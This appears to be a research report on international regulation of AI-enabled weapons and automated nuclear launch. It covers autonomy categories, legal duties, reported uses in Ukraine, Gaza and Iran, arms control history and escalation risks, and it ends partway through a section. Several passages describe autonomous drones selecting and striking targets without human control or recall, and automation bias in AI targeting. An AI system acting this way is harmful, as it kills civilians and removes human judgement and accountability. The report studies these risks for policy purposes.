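# International rules for AI weapons and for automation in nuclear launch decisions

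## What counts as an AI weapon and which laws already apply

Some weapons carry artificial intelligence (AI) software that steers them or selects their targets. Other AI software is separate from the weapons and only proposes targets to officers. The nuclear powers also rely on automated sensors and communication links to warn of an attack and transmit a launch order. No treaty deals specifically with AI in any of these roles, though the general law of war applies to all of them.

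Since 2014, governments have met under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) to discuss whether weapons that choose their own targets need special rules. This 1980 treaty restricts weapons such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. The Turkish outlet A News reported that in November 2026 a conference of the treaty's members gave a group of government experts two more years to work on a text, without deciding whether it will be legally binding.

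### Who picks the target

"AI weapon" is a loose term. A remotely piloted drone may have no AI in its targeting, and a weapon can find its own targets without anything that engineers today would call AI. Israel's Harpy drone has been able to detect and destroy radar transmitters by itself since the early 1990s, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*. The usual categories are therefore based on the human's role. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for the US Congress, shows that the American definitions are too. The "loop" in the table is the cycle of finding a target, deciding to attack it and attacking.

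| Category | Who selects the target | Place of the human | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remotely operated weapon | A pilot, who also steers to impact | Direct control | Ordinary first-person-view drone |
| Semi-autonomous weapon system | An operator; the weapon then homes in by itself | In the loop | Fire-and-forget missile |
| Operator-supervised autonomous weapon system | Software, while an operator watches and can stop it | On the loop | Altius drone, as its maker markets it |
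| Autonomous weapon system without supervision | Software | Out of the loop | Harpy |
| AI decision-support system | A person, from targets that software has found or ranked | Approves before anyone fires | Maven Smart System |

The same attack drone can fall into each of these categories. Suppose it has a camera, an explosive charge, a radio link and a small computer, and an army wants to destroy enemy supply trucks on a road that civilians also use.

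In the simplest case, a pilot flies the drone while watching video from its camera. She finds a truck, judges from its markings and load that it belongs to the enemy, checks who is standing nearby and steers the drone into the truck. She can see what the camera shows until the last second, so she can turn away if a cyclist comes round the corner.

If the drone also has a tracker, the pilot still finds the truck and makes the same judgement, but she then marks the truck on her screen and the software follows it to impact, even if jamming cuts the radio. In *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, Kramer (2026) describes this "last mile" guidance in both Russian and Ukrainian drones. A human chose the truck, but if the cyclist arrives between lock and impact, there may be no way to call the drone off.

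A user who sends the drone out to search knows much less. An officer draws a box on a map, sets a time limit, chooses the class "military truck" and launches. The software compares camera images with patterns from its training, and the drone dives at a match. The officer knows the class, the box and whatever that morning's intelligence reported about the road, but not which truck the drone will hit, when, or who will be next to it. The drone is operator-supervised if the video link holds and someone is watching with an abort button. Without a link, no human makes any further decision after launch.

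The line between locking onto a target and searching for one is not always clear. Under the Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapons, a weapon still counts as semi-autonomous if an operator has selected a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of tanks. A Just Security article describes a hypothetical brigade that launches a swarm of drones at such a formation twenty minutes after scouts spotted it. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to hide. If the drones search for them, it is unclear whether they are still attacking what a human selected, because the Pentagon has not specified how tight a group must be.

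The same drone can fly in more than one mode, so its hardware does not settle whether it counts as autonomous, and outsiders may struggle to establish which mode its users chose. The American company Anduril has marketed its Altius drones as having an operator on the loop, but its chief executive said in 2023 that an operator makes the final decision on each target, which puts that person in the loop. A 2021 United Nations report described possible autonomous use of the Turkish Kargu-2 drone against convoys and retreating fighters in Libya. The drone's manufacturer disputes this.

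Decision-support software is used earlier, when targets are being chosen. It might find the truck in satellite images, rank it above a fuel depot and suggest a drone that can reach it. An officer then approves the strike, and a pilot flies the mission exactly as in the first case. The software doesn't fire anything itself, but the officer may know little beyond what is on the screen, and people tend to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. Psychologists call this automation bias.

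### The duties that already exist

International humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, applies to autonomous weapons even though it has no specific rules on autonomy. The principle of distinction allows attackers to target only combatants and military objectives. Proportionality forbids an attack even on a lawful target if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the anticipated military advantage. The duty of precautions requires attackers to do what is feasible to verify the target, to choose means that spare civilians, and to call off the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is civilian or the harm would be excessive.

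The fullest written version of these rules is Additional Protocol I of 1977 to the Geneva Conventions. The United States, Israel and Iran never ratified it, but the core of all three rules still binds them as customary law, meaning practice that states accept as obligatory.

The same rules apply whether a pilot controls the drone or an officer sends it out to search, but the checks happen at different times. The pilot can check everything in the final seconds. The officer must do all his checking before launch, and can only limit the search area, the search time and the class of target. Those limits may well be enough on an empty desert track behind enemy lines, but it is hard to see how they could be enough on a market road at noon.

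Proportionality looks like the hardest duty to hand over to software, because someone has to decide how many civilian deaths the destruction of a target would justify. Engineers can measure how often a program mistakes a bus for a truck, but the truck's military value depends on circumstances that a picture of it doesn't show. A truck full of shells matters more just before an offensive than just before a ceasefire.

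Before a weapon reaches the battlefield, Article 36 of the Protocol also requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Software makes this review harder to finish because an update can expand what a weapon does a week after lawyers have approved it. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) raises this problem for military procurement generally. US policy partly addresses it by requiring a system to be retested when machine learning or another change alters how it operates.

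All these duties fall on people and states. The Protocol's rule on precautions applies to "those who plan or decide upon an attack", which cannot include a drone, because no court can question or punish it. Small Wars Journal notes that commanders remain legally responsible for the systems they use, but also raises the question of whether the engineer, the manufacturer, the commander or the state is accountable when software chose the target. A state is responsible for what its armed forces do, but criminal guilt is harder to establish, because war crimes generally require intent or knowledge, and a commander who launched in good faith may have had neither. Evidence may also be lacking, since a drone without a data link may leave no video and no operator's log.

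Almost no government denies these duties, but governments disagree about whether a person can fulfill them in advance, through design, orders and the decision to launch, or must judge each attack. US policy takes the more permissive view. According to the Congressional Research Service, its standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment" does not require manual control of the weapon.

### Treaty, declaration and policy

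Any new limit also needs a legal form, which determines what a government risks by ignoring it. A treaty binds the states that join it. A state that breaks the treaty violates international law and is accountable to the other parties, and a state that wants to leave normally has to withdraw formally. The CCW's protocols are treaties.

A political declaration is a public promise without legal force. In November 2023 the US State Department issued one on the responsible military use of AI and autonomy, and 58 states had endorsed it a year later. A government that disregards it damages its reputation and perhaps loses some goodwill.

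National policy binds only a government's own officials, and that government can change it without other countries' agreement. The Pentagon's directive does not prohibit autonomous weapons, contrary to many news reports, and the deputy secretary of defense can waive its senior-level review when the military need is urgent. In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update within 90 days.

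### What armies have done so far

The public evidence comes largely from warring parties, companies and unnamed officials. The evidence of AI-assisted targeting is much better than the evidence of autonomous attack.

In Ukraine, AI is widely used for individual tasks such as recognising objects in drone footage, tracking a target and navigating without satellite signals. *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, found that such systems typically do not carry out the whole sequence of finding, selecting and engaging targets. A developer told the Kyiv Independent that full autonomy was already feasible in one-off demonstrations, but that mass deployment was still far off.

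The main candidate for the whole sequence is the V2U, a Russian attack drone that appeared in February 2025. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* concludes that Russia has "likely fielded" a fully autonomous system. Ukrainian analysts found no parts in the wreckage that would let an operator control the drone, but they found enough computing power to run recognition software. In combat, the drones appeared to choose targets independently. The conclusion is reasonable, but it is inferred from debris and behaviour.

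Investigators know more about a strike on the city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026, in which a Russian Molniya drone killed three civilians. According to Ukrainian experts and officials whom Kramer interviewed, people programmed the drone to fly to a particular gas station, where its software was to pick the exact target, most likely propane tanks. It hit a wall first. The drone flew in a group of about six, none of which transmitted radio signals. An unencrypted Nvidia minicomputer held terrain images and code that showed which objects the drone was trained to attack. Nvidia confirmed the computer model from photographs of two other drones. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of the article, notes that the article does not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the civilians. Even if every detail is right, this drone falls between the locked drone and the searching one, because humans chose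 the place and left software to choose the object within it.

The evidence on Ukraine's own use is less clear. The drone developer Alexander Kokhanovskyy claims that in mid-2024, near Chasiv Yar, ten quadcopters in a "Terminator mode" flew without any link to an operator and attacked whatever they found. Piloted drones sent afterwards found, in his words, a couple of soldiers and one truck. Nobody has published footage, and a Ukrainian major denied that his forces use drones that select and strike targets on their own, according to 24 Канал's *Автономний український дрон таємно знищував російських солдатів*. Kyiv has not confirmed the test. But the former defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov has said that Ukraine is testing AI in Russian-annexed Crimea that selects targets independently, with no deaths reported so far.

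The best-known reporting on military AI in Gaza concerns decision support. In April 2024, Yuval Abraham wrote in +972 Magazine that a system called Lavender marked people as suspected militants and that officers often spent about 20 seconds on a name before approving a strike. His account was based on interviews with six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants and described its systems as tools for analysts.

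The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026 is the largest documented case of AI-assisted targeting. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* describes how the American software, Maven, works. Image-recognition models mark possible targets in satellite or drone video with a yellow box. A user selects one, compares the available aircraft or missiles by distance, fuel and time to strike, and orders the attack from the same screen. Analysts are supposed to validate the labels. With Maven's help, US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and the count reached 13,000 after a month, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026).

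Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands US forces in the region, said that humans would always make the final decision on what to shoot, DefenseScoop reported. No source used here contradicts him. A rate of 1,000 targets a day averages one every 86 seconds, but this does not measure how long anyone spent on each target, because many teams presumably worked in parallel and many targets came from lists that predate the war. The pace does explain the concern in the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that officers may rely on the system too much.

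On the first day, a Tomahawk missile hit an elementary school in Minab and killed at least 168 people, more than 100 of them under 12, according to UN and Iranian officials. The school stood beside a Revolutionary Guard naval installation and had once been inside its perimeter. Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (2026) cites a CNN report that the command had taken the coordinates from outdated intelligence. In late March, members of Congress were still waiting to learn whether Maven was involved. Former officials and other sources told Albergotti (*Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, 2026) that human analysts had missed a new wall and entrance in satellite images, and that software might have caught the change. If they are right, people approved the target at every stage, but their approval did not protect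 the school because they relied on information that was years old.

### Software as the weapon

CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, published in mid-2026, argues that the rules for autonomous weapons should cover the targeting software itself. The Pentagon defines these weapons by function, as systems that can select and engage targets without further human intervention. Software that merges sensor feeds, assigns targets to drones and determines when they strike could meet that definition as well as any munition. CSIS would therefore count any "agent" with that ability as an autonomous weapon system, whether it sits in a drone or directs a hundred of them. The Pentagon's directive currently exempts systems that are not weapon systems, so software outside the definition can avoid the testing and senior review it requires.

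The reasoning from function is sound, but it covers less than it first appears to. As CSIS describes Maven, a person must order the strike, so the system falls outside the proposed definition. But CSIS also writes that the directive would cover any agent whose actions can lead to a kill, which would include Maven and perhaps a good deal of ordinary intelligence software. One part of the support CSIS finds in the White House memorandum is weak, because the sentence on accountability "at every level of command" concerns the privacy and civil liberties of Americans.

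CSIS is also inconsistent about whether such systems are already in use. It says that no one has fielded true end-to-end autonomy on a drone, but later that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems. CSIS wants the United States to experiment with autonomy sooner, with testing and accountability. A government that wanted tighter limits could adopt the same definition, but would have to decide whether the weapon includes the target data it relies on. At Minab, according to accounts so far, the fatal error was an old entry in a target file.

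## Why some past limits on weapons held and others failed

Governments that want limits on AI weapons can study more than 150 years of agreements about other weapons. Armies have mostly avoided using exploding bullets and blinding lasers, but promises to spare merchant crews and cities broke down within the first year of the Second World War.

In *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, Scharre and Lamberth (2022) studied why some limits on weapons held and others failed, using cases from ancient India to the war in Ukraine. Watts (2015), a law professor and US Army reserve lawyer, examined the same question in *Regulation-Tolerant Weapons, Regulation-Resistant Weapons and the Law of War*.

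### What makes a limit hold

Scharre and Lamberth count a limit as a success if it restrains what states develop, stockpile, deploy or use. Governments first have to want the limit, and they weigh a weapon's military value against its perceived horror, which includes the wounds it causes, the harm to civilians and the danger that it sets off a war or an arms race. Military value usually outweighs horror, as it has with nuclear weapons, which cause far more suffering than gas but which the nuclear powers have kept because nothing else gives such an advantage.

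A limit that governments want can still fail. For it to hold, they need a clear line between what they allow and what they forbid, and their forces must be able to respect that line in combat. They also need to see whether others comply, through inspectors, satellites or observation of the battlefield. Agreement is easier when only a few states have to join. The economist Thomas Schelling explained that a simple line such as "no gas" matters between enemies who can barely communicate, because "some gas" raises the questions of how much, where and under what circumstances.

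According to Scharre and Lamberth, limits on weapons hold in wartime mainly because governments fear retaliation. They found that an agreement's legal status made little or no difference. Governments broke binding treaties in both world wars, but the Australia Group, an informal arrangement from 1985 with no legal force, has slowed the spread of chemical and biological weapons technology.

Watts concentrates on the weapon itself. He thinks its effectiveness matters most, meaning whether it can reach enemies other weapons cannot and whether it can win a war. His example of reach is incendiary weapons, because burning fuel gets into bunkers. They remain lawful against military targets despite long campaigns against them. He also considers how new the weapon is, how widely armies have deployed it, whether military hospitals can treat its wounds, whether it upsets the balance of power, and how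 notorious it is with the public.

### Bullets, balloons and gas

In 1863 the Russian military developed a bullet that exploded on hitting a hard surface, to use against ammunition stores. Four years later it had a version that also exploded in soft targets, including people. Russia then called a conference, and in the St Petersburg Declaration of 1868 European powers renounced explosive or inflammable projectiles weighing less than 400 grams. Modern armies break the letter of this rule by using tracer rounds and small grenades that weigh less than that. But they have not commonly used bullets meant to explode inside a body. They gave up little, since an ordinary bullet already disables a soldier.

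In 1899, governments agreed on three more bans at The Hague. One prohibited dropping projectiles from balloons, but only for five years, because nobody knew what aircraft could eventually do. States renewed it in 1907, but France, Germany, Japan and Russia did not ratify the renewal. A month into the First World War, a German airship bombed Liège and killed nine civilians, and soon all sides were bombing cities. This case fits Watts's criterion of reach well, because aircraft could attack places far behind the front.

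The ban on expanding bullets, which flatten in the body and widen the wound, lasted much better, even though the bullets are useful. Police officers prefer them because they stop a person more reliably and are less likely to pass through and hit a bystander. Armies have generally avoided them. The United States never joined the ban, but its forces use them only in narrow situations such as hostage rescue. Lena Trabucco, of the University of Copenhagen's Centre for Military Studies, is more pessimistic and concludes from the case that weak enforcement leaves humanitarian law fragile. Her view is compatible with the ban's record, since most armies comply but little would stop a government that decided it had a good reason not to.

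The third ban covered only gas spread by projectiles. On 22 April 1915, near Ypres, German soldiers opened 5,730 canisters by hand and let the wind carry 170 tons of chlorine towards the French and British lines. Germany argued that this was legal because it had fired no projectiles. It had fired none in the Ypres attack, but German artillery had already fired gas shells twice before, with no effect. Britain retaliated with chlorine a few months later, and the armies had fired 66 million gas shells by the end of the war. Both sides were desperate to break the stalemate and did not yet know how little gas would help. Gas killed about 90,000 people, less than one per cent of the war's dead.

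The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of chemical and bacteriological weapons in war. Many governments added that they would no longer feel bound if an enemy used gas against them. Britain, the United States, Germany and the Soviet Union each entered the Second World War with tens of thousands of tons of mustard gas, and almost none of it reached a battlefield. Armies had learned that gas did little to troops with masks and that the enemy would retaliate with gas. Japan used gas in China, which had none to fire back. Germany murdered people with gas in the Holocaust but made no significant use of it against armies that could retaliate.

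Later governments have broken the ban where they expected no retaliation. Syria used gas on its own population both before and after it joined the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, which also forbids states to make or keep such weapons. By 2022 the convention's inspectors had verified the destruction of 99 per cent of the stockpiles its members had declared.

### Rules that did not survive combat

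The London Naval Treaty of 1930 and a protocol of 1936 required submarines to warn a merchant ship before attacking it and to bring its crew to safety. Those duties came from rules written for surface warships. A submarine that surfaces to give a warning loses its main protection, and it has no room for another ship's crew.

Governments knew this from the First World War, when Britain armed its merchant ships and told them to ram surfaced submarines. On the day Britain declared war in 1939, Hitler still ordered his submarines to obey the rules. Britain armed its merchant ships again, and their crews could call warships by radio. Within weeks Germany allowed attacks without warning on several kinds of merchant ship. The US Navy ordered unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan a few hours after the attack on Pearl Harbor.

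The rule that submarines must warn merchant ships before sinking them failed because a captain who obeyed it might lose his submarine. Britain's 1921–22 proposal to ban submarines completely would have avoided this problem, but France and others refused. Scharre and Lamberth partly blame the lack of a simple line like "no gas" for the failure, but the duty to warn was also simple.

Restraint in bombing lasted slightly longer. In September 1939 President Roosevelt asked the warring governments not to bomb civilians, and Britain, France and Germany agreed. Germany bombed Warsaw anyway, arguing that the city was defended. But Hitler ordered his air force to attack only military targets in Britain, which could retaliate. On 24 August 1940 some German bombers lost their way at night and hit central London. Britain bombed Berlin in return, and Germany began its bombing campaign against London.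 Both sides had wanted to avoid this, but they had allowed bombing near cities with bombs that often missed, so a navigation error could not be distinguished from a deliberate violation.

### Banning a weapon outright

Later treaties often forbade states to own a weapon, which removed commanders' temptation to use it. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 forbids its members to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons. The Soviet Union joined while building a second generation of them in a huge secret programme that continued into the 1990s. The convention has no inspectors. A member that suspects another can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Inspections would be difficult anyway, because the same skills and equipment are used to make vaccines and medicines. Scharre and Lamberth still call the convention one of the most successful bans ever.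 Unless success only means that armies don't use biological weapons in war, that seems generous for a treaty that a superpower violated for about twenty years.

The ban on blinding lasers is a clearer success. In the early 1990s, engineers were close to building lasers that could permanently blind soldiers, and in 1995 the CCW's members banned lasers "specifically designed" to do so. Many armies could build such a laser, but none has fielded one. They lose little by complying because they may still use lasers that dazzle an enemy temporarily. The rule also depends on a weapon's purpose, so it is less likely to go out of date than a technical limit like the 400-gram limit of 1868.

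The CCW first restricted how landmines could be used. Its 1980 protocol banned mines in towns unless an army marked the minefield or was targeting a nearby military objective. Many armies ignored this, and by the mid-1990s more than 110 million mines lay in 68 countries. A conference in 1995–96 produced stricter rules but no ban, because every member had to consent. Canada then invited willing states to negotiate outside the CCW, and 122 of them signed the Mine Ban Treaty in 1997.

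By 2022 the treaty banning antipersonnel mines had 164 members, and states had removed or destroyed more than 53 million of the mines. The United States, Russia and China had not joined. Human Rights Watch found that Russian forces used at least seven types of antipersonnel mine in Ukraine in 2022. Ukraine and Finland, which both border Russia, had already suggested in 2014 that they might leave the treaty. Scharre and Lamberth warned that other states might conclude from Ukraine that a weapon useful for defending a border mattered more than international goodwill.

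The 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions followed the same model. Cluster munitions scatter small bomblets over a wide area, and between 5 and 15 per cent of the common types fail to explode and remain a danger to civilians. By 2022, 123 states had joined, and none of them had used the weapon, but Syria, Saudi Arabia and Russia, which had not joined, had used it.

Both treaties have a simple rule and complicated definitions. The mine ban leaves out mines that vehicles set off. The cluster ban exempts weapons with fewer than ten bomblets if each one weighs more than four kilograms, can switch itself off and destroy itself, and "is designed to detect and engage a single target object". Australia wanted this exemption so it could keep an artillery shell that releases two anti-tank munitions. The drafters treated a munition that finds its own target as safer for civilians than one that falls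 at random. Supporters of autonomous weapons could cite this as a precedent.

Lawyers disagree about what lesson to draw from the limits on mines. Scharre and Lamberth conclude that bans work better than rules on use. The Yale Law Journal comment *The Case for Regulating Fully Autonomous Weapons* takes the stricter CCW protocol of 1996 as a model and argues that the United States, China and Russia are more likely to obey regulation than a ban. The choice between a ban and regulation depends partly on whose behaviour a treaty has to change. The mine ban removed mines from the arsenals of most countries, but it left the three most powerful armies free to use them.

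### Nuclear limits and the end of New START

Nuclear weapons are Watts's best example of resistance to regulation, because no specific rule in the law of war restricts their use. The two superpowers still agreed to limit their arsenals. In 1972 the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks froze the construction of launchers for intercontinental missiles, and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty restricted missile defences. A 1987 treaty banned ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, and START, the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty of 1991, brought cuts. The rules were complicated, but only two governments had to agree on them. They also applied in peacetime, each side could check much of the other's arsenal by satellite, and neither had to give up its ability to retaliate.

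Some of these deals later collapsed because of missiles in countries that had not signed them. The United States left the missile defence treaty in 2002 because it was worried about North Korea and Iran. In 2007, Russia began complaining that the treaty banning intermediate-range missiles did not bind China. Russia later tested missiles that this treaty prohibited, and the United States withdrew from it in 2019.

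New START, which took effect in 2011, was the last remaining treaty limiting US and Russian nuclear arsenals. It allowed each side 1,550 deployed warheads, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers in total, according to The Kyiv Independent's *New START expires, frees US, Russia from decades of nuclear arms restrictions* (2026). Inspectors from each country visited the other's bases, and the two governments exchanged more than 25,000 notifications about weapon movements, an expert told NPR in *For the first time in decades, the U.S. and Russia have* (2026). Russia stopped the inspections and data exchanges in 2023, but both sides said they still respected the limits.

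New START expired on 5 February 2026. Vladimir Putin had offered to keep its main limits for another year, but Donald Trump gave no formal response, according to Reuters' *'New Start' nuclear treaty expires, removing key constraints on Russia and US*. Thomas DiNanno, the US under secretary of state for arms control, told the Conference on Disarmament that the limits had expired, and called a treaty with only one other nuclear power "simply inappropriate in 2026", as quoted in Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026). China, which has an estimated 600 warheads compared with about 4,000 each for the United States and Russia, refuses to negotiate while the gap is so large. Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, mentioned a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months, but saw little agreement on what should follow.

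On 19 November 2026, Trump, Putin and Xi declared in Shenzhen that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". They promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no date and announced no arms control talks, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

The naval treaties between the world wars had ended in a similar way. In 1922 Britain, the United States and Japan fixed the tonnage of their large warships at a ratio of 5 to 5 to 3, with smaller shares for France and Italy. Japan had long resented its share and let the limits lapse after 14 years. A cap on numbers preserves a balance of power, so governments that expect a better balance without the cap have a reason to leave.

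### The cases side by side

In the table, a plus means that a factor favoured the limit, a minus means that it worked against the limit, and a zero means that it mattered little or pulled both ways. Most of the facts come from Scharre and Lamberth, but they did not score the cases factor by factor, so the marks are open to argument.

| Limit | Low military value | Strong horror | Clear line | Visible violations | Few states needed | What happened |
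|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploding bullets, 1868 | + | + | + | + | 0 | Armies kept to the spirit |
| Balloon bombing, 1899 | − | 0 | 0 | + | 0 | Failed in 1914 |
| Expanding bullets, 1899 | 0 | + | + | + | 0 | Largely held |
| Gas shells, 1899 | − | 0 | − | + | 0 | Failed by 1915 |
| Gas and germs in war, 1925 | + | + | + | + | 0 | Mostly held in the Second World War; some later violations |
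| Submarine rules, 1930 and 1936 | − | + | 0 | + | 0 | Collapsed in war |
| Biological weapons, 1972 | + | + | 0 | − | − | Secret Soviet programme |
| Blinding lasers, 1995 | + | + | + | 0 | − | Held |
| Antipersonnel mines, 1997 | − | + | + | + | − | Major powers stayed out |
| Cluster munitions, 2008 | − | + | + | + | − | Major powers stayed out |
| US–Soviet and US–Russian nuclear limits, 1972–2026 | 0 | + | 0 | + | + | Worked for decades, then lapsed |

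Military value separates the successes from the failures better than horror does, since most of these weapons horrified people. The five limits with a minus in the military value column either collapsed in war or failed to win over the major powers. Low military value favored the Biological Weapons Convention, at least if Watts is right that germs never offered much advantage, but its members could not check what was happening in one another's laboratories.

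### Does the list only explain the past?

A sceptic can object that Scharre, Lamberth and Watts took their factors from the cases the factors are supposed to explain. There are few cases and many factors, so some combination will fit almost any outcome.

Gas shows how serious this problem is. It has a minus for military value in 1899 and a plus in 1925, because armies learned only during the First World War that gas rarely wins battles. An official who filled in the table in 1910 could not have known this. The horror score has the same weakness. It is hard to say why blinding a soldier with a laser is worse than killing him with a bullet, and Scharre and Lamberth admit that people's choice of which weapons to call inhumane is "not always logical".

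Whether a limit counts as a success also depends on when it is judged. In 2022 Scharre and Lamberth listed New START and its predecessors as successful, but the lapsed treaty on intermediate-range missiles as successful only until it "collapsed in multipolar world". In 2026 New START would probably get the second label too. When a case does not fit, they point to another factor. For example, nuclear treaties had complicated rules but only two parties.

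The objection weakens the scores more than it weakens the explanations behind them. Several cases have direct evidence of what governments were thinking at the time. States wrote their right to retaliate with gas into their ratifications of the Geneva Protocol, and Hitler's orders of 1939 and 1940 show that he wanted to avoid provoking an air war against cities. Both are evidence of fear of retaliation that doesn't rely on the outcome.

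A forecast is a better test of Watts's six criteria. In *Autonomous weapons* (2016), he applied them to autonomous weapons and predicted that states were unlikely to accept a specific treaty in the immediate future, mainly because they did not know how effective the weapons would be. Ten years later there is still no such treaty. This is only slight evidence for his criteria, because arms control is rare and a prediction of no treaty is usually right.

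### Three possible rules for AI

Nobody knows how the following rules would turn out, so hindsight cannot affect their scores.

| Possible rule | Low military value | Strong horror | Clear line | Visible violations | Few states needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No autonomous weapons at all | − | 0 | − | − | − |
| No autonomous weapons that target people | 0 | + | 0 | − | − |
| No automated nuclear launch | + | + | 0 | − | + |

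A ban on all autonomous weapons looks least likely to hold. Armies want drones that can still find a target after jamming has cut the radio link, and some have owned autonomous weapons like the Harpy for decades. The banned category is hard to define when one drone can fly in several modes, some more autonomous than others. Violations would be even harder to detect, because a guided bomb looks the same from outside with or without forbidden software. Inspectors could examine the code, but as Scharre and Lamberth point out, a government could install an update after they left. The technology is also cheap and widespread, so a large number of states would have to join.

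Armies would lose less from a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, because they could still use autonomous weapons against radars, ships and tanks. The mine treaty makes a similar distinction, banning mines that a person sets off but allowing those that a vehicle sets off. The distinction is less clear than it sounds, because a drone that attacks a truck also kills the driver. The ban would still be hard to verify, since nobody can tell from a body whether a pilot or a program chose the target. Scharre and Lamberth suggest avoiding this problem by banning all small armed drones, whatever software they carry. Outsiders could spot violations of that rule much more easily, because a drone's size and weapons are visible and hard to change. But armies would give up far more military capability, because the rule would also ban the piloted drones on which both armies in Ukraine depend.

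Of the limits under discussion, a ban on automated nuclear launch most resembles the past limits that held. Only nine states have nuclear weapons, and few leaders would want a machine that could start a nuclear war without them, unless they feared that a first strike would kill them before they could respond. "Only a human may order a launch" is a short rule, although it leaves open how much of the warning and advice behind that order may come from software. The ban's main weakness is that rivals probably could not verify what role AI plays in another country's nuclear command system. The Biological Weapons Convention was also hard to verify, and the Soviet Union exploited that. But a government that secretly automated its own launch decision would expose itself to the system's mistakes, which gives it less reason to cheat.

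## The arguments for and against negotiating ground rules

People who want new international rules for autonomous weapons worry about different dangers. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the Geneva organisation that promotes the law of war, mainly wants to protect civilians and soldiers from weapons whose users cannot know whom they will hit. Its *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) calls for a treaty that bans some autonomous weapons and restricts the rest. Kahn (2023), in *Ground Rules for the Age of AI Warfare*, is more concerned about an accident that draws two countries into a war, and proposes an agreement on how to handle such accidents. Russia, however, considers existing law sufficient.

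The case for new rules rests on five arguments. They do not all support the same rule, and some of their premises are much weaker than others.

### Escalation by accident

*Premise 1. Opposing autonomous systems can react to each other faster than people can intervene.*

In *AI and International Stability* (2021), published by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre fear that each military will hand decisions to machines because it expects its rivals to do so. A sceptic can answer that armies have used automated weapons for decades without starting a war by accident. Scharre counted at least 30 countries with air defences or vehicle protection systems that have autonomous modes in his Foreign Affairs article *The Perilous Coming Age of AI Warfare*. But these systems mostly shoot down incoming missiles and shells while an operator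 watches, so they seldom fight each other, whereas armed drones patrolling both sides of a disputed border might.

*Premise 2. Software will mishandle tense situations that a soldier could manage.*

A soldier can follow an order such as "defend our territorial claims, but don't start a war". Horowitz and Scharre wrote in 2021 that even the most advanced AI could not understand such broad guidance. Language models have since become good at following loosely worded instructions, which weakens that claim, though judging a border standoff is a harder test. A programmer can tell a drone never to fire first, which would help because soldiers sometimes panic. But a drone can cause a crisis merely by crossing a border, and if it has no radio link, its owner cannot call it back when the politics change. Horowitz and Scharre compare this to the Battle of New Orleans, which British and American troops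 fought because they had not yet heard that their governments had made peace.

*Premise 3. A government may mistake an accident for a deliberate attack.*

Kahn's own opening example seems to count against this. On 14 March 2023, two Russian fighter jets harassed an American Reaper drone over the Black Sea for nearly half an hour. One clipped its propeller, and the American operators had to crash the drone into the sea. Moscow gave the pilots medals, and no fighting followed. Governments may find it easier to overlook the loss of a machine than the death of a crew. However, people controlled all three aircraft, so Washington knew it was dealing with human decisions. If an autonomous drone sank a patrol boat, the boat's government could not tell whether anyone had ordered the attack, and the drone's owner might not know at first what had happened.

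### The flash crash comparison

Writers on military AI often compare this danger to the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when American share prices collapsed and recovered within about half an hour. According to US regulators, it began when an investment fund started a program to sell 75,000 stock index futures. The program set its pace by trading volume, regardless of price. High-frequency trading programs bought the contracts and quickly resold them to one another, which raised the volume, so the fund's program sold faster. The Dow Jones index was down almost 1,000 points at its lowest. A five-second trading pause at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange halted the slide in futures, and exchanges later cancelled trades made at absurd prices.

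The comparison is useful because each program followed its owner's instructions, and the trouble came from how the programs interacted, which nobody could have found by testing one program alone. Militaries are in a worse position than traders because they first encounter the enemy's software in a crisis.

The comparison between trading programs and armed drones is weak because drones act much more slowly. Trading programs can exchange thousands of orders in a few seconds, but a drone has to fly to its target, and it soon runs out of fuel or explosives. Unless a government has also automated its reinforcements, someone has to order the next wave. Horowitz and Scharre accept that in most cases humans would still decide how to respond to an incident. The comparison fits cyberattacks better, because software can attack other software without having to fly to a target.

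The analogy with the flash crash is also weak because fighting is harder to stop than trading. The exchange could pause everyone's trading at once and cancel sales afterwards. No one has that authority over two hostile armies, and deaths cannot be reversed. A clash between drones would therefore probably develop more slowly than the flash crash but be harder to end. Although the analogy gives governments little reason to expect a full war within minutes, it does give them a good reason to agree in advance on a substitute for the trading pause, such as a hotline and a way to withdraw the drones.

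### A race that rewards cutting tests

*Premise 1. Governments will field weapons too early if they think their rivals are about to.*

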